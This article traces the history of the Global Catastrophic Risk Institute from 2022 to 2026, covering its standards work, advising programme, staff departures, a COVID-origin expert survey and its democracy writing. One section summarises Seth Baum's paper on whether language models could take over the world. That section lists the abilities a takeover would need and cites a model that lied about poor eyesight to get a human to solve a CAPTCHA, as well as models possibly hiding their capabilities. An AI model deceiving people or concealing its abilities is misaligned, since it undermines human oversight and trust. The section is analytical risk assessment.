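NIST published the first version of its framework in January 2023. In it, NIST advises organisations to safely stop developing or using an AI system when it presents catastrophic risks, until they can manage those risks. Barrett had wanted the framework to include this sort of advice, but many other people also commented on it, so it is hard to tell how much difference he made.

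Baum and Owe joined an expert group at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards. The group was writing P2863, a set of recommended practices for how organisations govern their use of AI. Baum and Owe wanted it to cover catastrophic risks and the interests of nonhumans. At the end of 2022, GCRI reported that the work was continuing and that it planned to stay involved. Its 2024 report, which has no section on outreach, does not mention the standard, so there is no result by which to judge Baum and Owe's contribution.

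### Should governments hear about AGI?

As GCRI did more of this work, it had to decide how openly to discuss AGI with officials. An official who understands the danger may support safety research or regulate the companies involved, but may also conclude that AGI would be a great source of power and that their country should build it first. GCRI considered the problem especially serious with governments because they both regulate and develop AI.

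GCRI interviewed knowledgeable people and found that the answer depended on what they expected from AGI and how they thought governments generally behave. GCRI said in 2021 that it had not resolved the question and had therefore published nothing on it. It planned to try again in 2022, but that year's report gives no result.

The 2020 survey provides some evidence on both sides. If no government was yet pursuing AGI aggressively, a warning might have given one the idea. But most of the work was private, so governments were more likely to act as regulators, and they could hardly regulate a danger that nobody had explained to them. Habryka's worry about approaching policymakers too early applies more strongly here than to most of GCRI's outreach, because a warning that gets an official interested in AGI cannot be taken back.

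By 2023 large language models had made AI a prominent subject in politics, and officials were going to hear about AGI whether or not GCRI told them. The remaining question was how to explain the risk without encouraging a race.

### Advice and fellowships

The Advising and Collaboration Program reached more people directly than any other part of GCRI. People could join by sending a short email, and participants ranged from undergraduates to senior professionals. The programme was very cheap to run at first. In 2019 GCRI reported that the programme's main expense was a $150 subscription to a telephone service.

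| Year | People who wrote in | People GCRI spoke to | Introductions made | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | not given | more than 50 | 27 | none |
| 2020 | 60 by July | 50 | 13 by July | none |
| 2021 | 96 | 81 | 44 | 12 |
| 2022 | 73 | 48 | 22 | 4 |
| 2023 | 50 | 43 | 54 | 3 |
| 2024 | not given | 23 | 16 | 3 |

The figure for 2022 comes from GCRI's *Summary of the 2022 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2022), which reported 54 calls with 48 people. The yearly report gives 54 as the number of people, apparently by mistake.

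Irlam helped pay for the programme from 2020 to 2023, and his interest in AI affected what it offered. The first round in 2020 centred on the AI projects he was funding, and GCRI paid small sums to some participants who contributed to them. GCRI's *Summary of the 2021 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2021) reports that 39 of the 96 people who wrote in that year were interested in its AI policy project, far more than in any other. Interest in nuclear war rose after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2023, about half the participants wanted careers in AI governance.

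GCRI found that advising people and doing its own research helped each other. Its 2021 publications are evidence of this, since all nine had several authors, many of them from outside GCRI. The benefit to the participants is harder to measure. Six gave testimonials in 2021, but in its yearly summaries GCRI counted conversations and introductions, not how many people later found work in the field.

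The fellowship began in 2021 to recognise people who had made significant contributions in collaboration with GCRI. Eight of the first twelve fellows had come through that year's advising programme, and two through earlier rounds. There were fewer fellows in later years, when GCRI was smaller, and their subjects were more varied. The four in 2022 worked on nuclear war, public health and possible paths to AGI. Two of the three in 2023 belonged to new organisations studying global catastrophic risk in Africa and the Spanish-speaking world. In 2024 GCRI chose one fellow for work on the field in Africa and another for work on peace and East Asia. The third was building connections with the insurance industry and working on undergraduate education.

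## 2022 to 2026: public outreach, departures and a team of one

GCRI began 2022 with a series of research projects and ended it considering whether to do less research and more public outreach. Baum attributed the change to the year's events. Russia invaded Ukraine in February, creating what he called "a historic nuclear crisis". Extreme weather struck many places that summer, and the cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed in November.

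Baum spent part of the year posting analyses of the war on social media, mainly about the danger of nuclear escalation, and discussing them with journalists. He wrote an article for BBC Future explaining how analysts estimate the risk of nuclear war, and a post on the EA Forum that included advice on personal preparedness and giving. GCRI concluded that the field had grown but still had very few people who engaged the public, and that more of them could help motivate wider action. It thought its broad expertise would be useful on complicated public issues, and that it might be able to handle the drawbacks of a public profile, such as online harassment.

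FTX's collapse affected the field more directly. Its philanthropic arm had briefly been a major funder of work on global catastrophic risk, so journalists became curious about the people and institutions involved. None of the larger GCRI grants that Baum (2025) lists in his *Curriculum Vitae* came from FTX, so the institute probably lost little money. It responded with a Statement on the Ethics of Funding Sources, about the need for organisations to evaluate the merits of prospective funders. That is hard for a small institute. FTX's investors missed the fraud despite having far more money to spend on checks, and an organisation that depends on two main donors can't easily turn one down.

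GCRI also published a Statement on Pluralism, which supports having people with diverse views in the field. The range of views in GCRI's own publications prompted the statement.

GCRI had made no definitive decisions about public outreach, but it expected outreach to become a significantly larger part of its work, with an emphasis on popular media and practical solutions. It would continue its work with NIST and the IEEE and the AI projects that Irlam had already funded. Its budget had fallen to about $350,000, and it had enough in reserve to last into early 2024. For the first time in the series, it did not ask for money to expand the team.

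GCRI reported nine publications for the year, four of them outside academic journals and books. It said its research had focused heavily on AI, but none of the nine was mainly about AI, perhaps because papers take so long to be published. One was about China and Western Australia as refuges from COVID-19. Their political systems differ greatly, but both were centralised, able to isolate themselves and highly motivated to keep the virus out. Another was Baum's review of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. He praised its scholarship but thought Ord concentrated too much on the most extreme catastrophes and was too confident that civilisation would withstand less extreme ones. *Long-term trajectories* makes a similar argument.

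### Two departures and a quiet year

In the 2022 report, Baum announced that Owe was leaving. Fitzgerald, the deputy director, left at about the same time, and only the two founders remained. In a statement that January, GCRI said that its team now consisted entirely of white men from very similar backgrounds and that it was not happy about this.

GCRI described 2023 as "a year of learning and transition" and a relatively quiet one. Live Forever Club, a longevity website, mentions two papers in its summary of the yearly report. One is a proposal for an "all-hazards" approach to policy, in which governments look for measures that help against several catastrophes at once. The other, by Baum and Andreas Vilhelmsson, is about nuclear winter, the severe disruption of the global environment that a large nuclear war may cause. They argued that public health specialists could do much to understand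 and reduce the harm but had so far done little, and they set out an agenda for research and policy.

The public outreach mostly did not happen in 2023 or 2024. Baum lists one popular article for 2023, in a New Jersey newspaper, about the environmental harm from widening a motorway, and none for 2024. In 2015, when he was a columnist for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he published 14. GCRI's *Speaking Engagements* lists two talks for 2023: an introduction to the field and a talk on strategy and careers to a student group at Yale. The list is probably incomplete, since Live Forever Club also mentions presentations on urban design and climate change.

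Losing half the team must have made outreach harder, since Owe and Fitzgerald had given five of the 13 talks listed in the 2022 report. But ChatGPT also made AI a public issue in these years, and Baum had studied AI risk for more than a decade. He had seen a need for people who could explain such events, but he published no popular article on this one until 2025. He may have spoken to journalists, which a list of articles wouldn't show.

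### What 168 experts thought about COVID-19

GCRI reported five publications in 2024. In one paper, Baum argued that climate change should count as a global catastrophic risk because nobody can rule out extreme harm. In another, he warned that people could manipulate an AI designed to follow society's combined values, much as they manipulate elections. A third was about whether diversity is good in itself.

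The most debated work was a survey of experts on the origin of COVID-19. Journalists had been quoting whichever scientists chose to speak up, so nobody knew what experts as a whole believed. According to Medical Brief, a South African news site, the idea came from John Halstead, a philosopher and film-maker who was making a documentary on the subject. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024), in *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, asked experts to compare two main explanations, a natural jump from animals to humans and an accident connected with biomedical research. Nemesys Insights, a consultancy, carried out the survey for GCRI.

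The researchers invited 1,138 experts, setting the number from each region by its scientific output in virology and epidemiology. They received usable answers from 168 people in 47 countries, nearly all of them virologists or epidemiologists. To protect people from pressure by governments or employers, they collected the answers anonymously and excluded countries that the campaign group Freedom House rates as "not free", including China and Russia. They asked for each estimate in several forms and varied the order of the explanations.

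On average, the experts gave a 77% chance to a natural origin and 21% to a research accident. Most were confident of a natural origin, with a median of 90%, but a smaller group with serious doubts lowered the average. One in five gave other explanations at least a 50% chance. About half thought major gaps remained in the research, and only 12% thought no more research was necessary.

Nine in ten experts expected the next pandemic to have a natural origin. The researchers also asked how knowing for certain where COVID-19 came from would change the experts' views. If it came from a research accident, 74% would change their views on how to prevent the first human infection, and many suggested stricter oversight of laboratories. Fewer than half would do so if the origin was natural. Most of those who made suggestions wanted more aggressive measures in either case, so governments needn't wait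 for an answer before acting.

On social media, some people praised the survey as important and others called it a "fake study". The low response rate is a weakness, because the 85% who gave no usable answers may think differently. Excluding China removed the scientists under the most pressure, but also some of those closest to the evidence. Virologists also have a professional interest in the answer, since proof of a laboratory accident would bring tighter rules for their work. That interest is less of a worry because Ackerman and colleagues found no significant difference between the estimates of virologists and epidemiologists. The survey is good evidence that most of these specialists favoured a natural origin, but it can't settle where the virus came from.

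### Could a language model take over the world?

In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) examined the fear that a language model could seize control of the world and kill everyone. Earlier research on AI takeover had mostly concerned hypothetical future systems. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were arguably the first real systems to make people worry about takeover.

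He considered two kinds of takeover. A single system might rapidly improve itself and overpower everyone, or people might hand over more and more of the economy to many connected systems until they could no longer remove them. Baum took from earlier theory seven characteristics that an AI might need to take over, and compared them with published evidence about the models of the time. The first six are abilities based on a list by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the seventh concerns the system's goals.

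| Characteristic | What it means | Baum's finding in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own abilities, perhaps repeatedly | Some gains in narrow areas such as coding |
| Strategizing | Planning for distant goals against intelligent opponents | Poor, even on basic tasks |
| Social manipulation | Getting people to help, knowingly or not | Some skill at deception |
| Hacking | Breaking into computers for its own ends | Useful to human hackers, but well short of acting alone |
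| Technology research | Inventing technologies to use against people | Useful to scientists, but unreliable |
| Economic productivity | Earning resources or replacing human workers | Promising, with doubts about reliability and profits |
| Dangerous goals | Pursuing aims that would end in catastrophe | Unresolved |

Baum expressed the risk as a simple product:

R = P<sub>T</sub> × P<sub>K</sub>

P<sub>T</sub> is the probability that an AI is able to take over, which depends on the six abilities. P<sub>K</sub> is the probability that an AI able to take over would then cause a catastrophe, which depends on its goals. For example, if a model had a one in a thousand chance of being able to take over and a one in two chance of then doing so disastrously, the risk would be one in two thousand. These figures are only illustrative, as Baum gave none. Nobody knows how to model the way the abilities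 interact, as when a system tricks an employee into revealing a password, and an AI might also need abilities that are not on the list.

Baum thought strategizing was arguably the most important ability, and the models did badly at it. In one test, researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that would still make sense with its words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does. It answered "We need both to survive", which makes no sense reversed. The evidence on manipulation was more worrying, because one model had persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have poor eyesight.

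On his website, Baum (2026) summarises the paper as finding that the models fell short on all seven characteristics, but the paper was more cautious about goals. A model built to predict text might have the goal of acquiring the world's computers to improve its predictions, or it might have no concept of a world outside the text. Baum left this open, but noted that a model without that concept would probably be unable to take over anyway.

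Baum put the probability that the models of the time could take over as low, "perhaps very low", but not zero, because they might have unnoticed abilities or be hiding what they could do. He thought governments could therefore concentrate on other problems with existing models while watching the seven characteristics for warning signs. He doubted that the risk justified extreme measures such as a worldwide ban on more advanced models, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centres, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed. Such a policy could increase the risk of nuclear war, the same kind of trade-off that Baum had studied with asteroids.

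Much of the paper's evidence is now out of date. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the think tank BISI of the official report of that name, cites a UK government finding that models could complete half of a set of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from a tenth in early 2024. Models have also become much better at planning and now carry out long programming tasks largely on their own. AI companies use them for much of the work of building new models. Baum had written that it would be "a much bigger concern" if existing models were doing most of the leading research on new ones.

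Baum's low estimate depended heavily on weaknesses that have since shrunk, so it can't simply be applied to today's models. Still, better abilities don't prove that a model could take over, let alone that it would try to. In all the hacking Baum described, people were using the models as tools, and the test results don't show whether a model would hack for its own purposes.

Baum has not withdrawn it. In April 2025 he was still sceptical, citing the theory that language models work as "bags of heuristics", or large collections of rules of thumb. A year later he described the past year's progress in AI as mixed. In July 2026 he wrote that his analysis found imminent takeover unlikely, though with "some worrying uncertainty", and published a commentary on recent AI cybersecurity incidents. The work listed on his site does not include a repeat of the seven-part assessment, although repeating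 it would be the obvious way to check for the warning signs he had asked others to monitor.

### Baum alone

In late 2024 Barrett became a senior technical advisor at the National Risk Management Center, part of the US Department of Homeland Security. The department had been one of GCRI's early funders, and Baum lists $185,000 in grants from it between 2013 and 2016. Barrett could not hold the government job and stay on as GCRI's director of research, so he left the core team, and Baum became its only member. Barrett became a senior advisor to GCRI, which said he would remain involved.

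In his letter in the 2024 report, Baum said that even at its largest, with five people, the team had been rather small for a ten-year-old institute. "I take full responsibility for this," he wrote. He repeated his complaint that funders preferred work on single risks, but added that GCRI could have done a lot differently. He had spent much of the year preparing GCRI to be more successful, including doing "a lot of things that I should have done a long time ago". He did not say what they were, but said much of the work should become visible in 2025.

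He decided against disbanding GCRI because he still saw a need for an independent institute that would compare the risks, find the connections between them and develop solutions for all of them together. People who work on one risk alone can make another worse. He admitted that success was not guaranteed, though he thought being small at least made GCRI more agile.

The case for such an institute is reasonable, but one person may not be able to do the job. Baum could still draw on outside collaborators, as he had for the COVID-19 survey, but money was a harder problem. The 2024 report contains no budget figure or request for donations, and Baum's selective list of grants includes only one since 2022, $53,000 from the investor Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Two years earlier, GCRI had been spending about $350,000 a year.

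### Democracy and catastrophe

No yearly report for 2025 has turned up since GCRI moved to its new website, gcri.org.

Baum's public writing increased in April 2025, when he published four commentaries through GCRI, on Ukraine, world peace, AI and democracy. He also gave an interview to the podcast AI and You. In March 2026, GCRI published a collection of articles by experts on world peace. In August it published a report on how militaries affect global catastrophic risk, which Baum wrote with four colleagues. The advising programme continued. Baum writes in his *Bio* that it has supported more than 300 people over seven years. This work was closer to the public role he had planned in 2022, though commentaries on GCRI's own site probably reach fewer readers than an article for the BBC.

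His main new subject is democracy in the United States. Between April 2025 and July 2026 he published seven articles on how it relates to catastrophic risk, including discussion of corruption, political organising and the decline of public participation. In a statement for the country's 250th birthday in July 2026, Baum named extreme catastrophe and the loss of democracy as two fundamental threats to the country. He called the Trump administration a major problem but traced many of the difficulties to around the 1970s, when he thinks Americans became more individualistic, more tolerant of inequality and less active in civic life.

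Baum included his own career among the causes. He wrote that experts like him had mostly given politically neutral advice directly to officials. This "cuts ordinary citizens out of the policy process", he argued, and leaves nobody ready to push back when officials go wrong. In 2015 he had been proudest of GCRI's access to decision-makers, and in 2018 he had cited its conversations with congressional staff as part of his case for $1.5 million in funding. He now wants experts to help citizens organise for better policies.

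As evidence, Baum credits the American campaigns for nuclear arms control in the 1980s with helping to end the Cold War, and says climate campaigners succeeded only after they turned from insiders to the grassroots. Both claims are hard to test, since changes in the Soviet leadership also mattered in the first case and changes in Congress in the second. Baum also gives a counterexample, public opposition to nuclear power, which he thinks rests on mistaken ideas about its risks. He responds that technical experts can inform what citizens fight for. He also wants citizens to help elect better politicians, but US law bars charities from campaigning for candidates, so GCRI would have to leave that to others.
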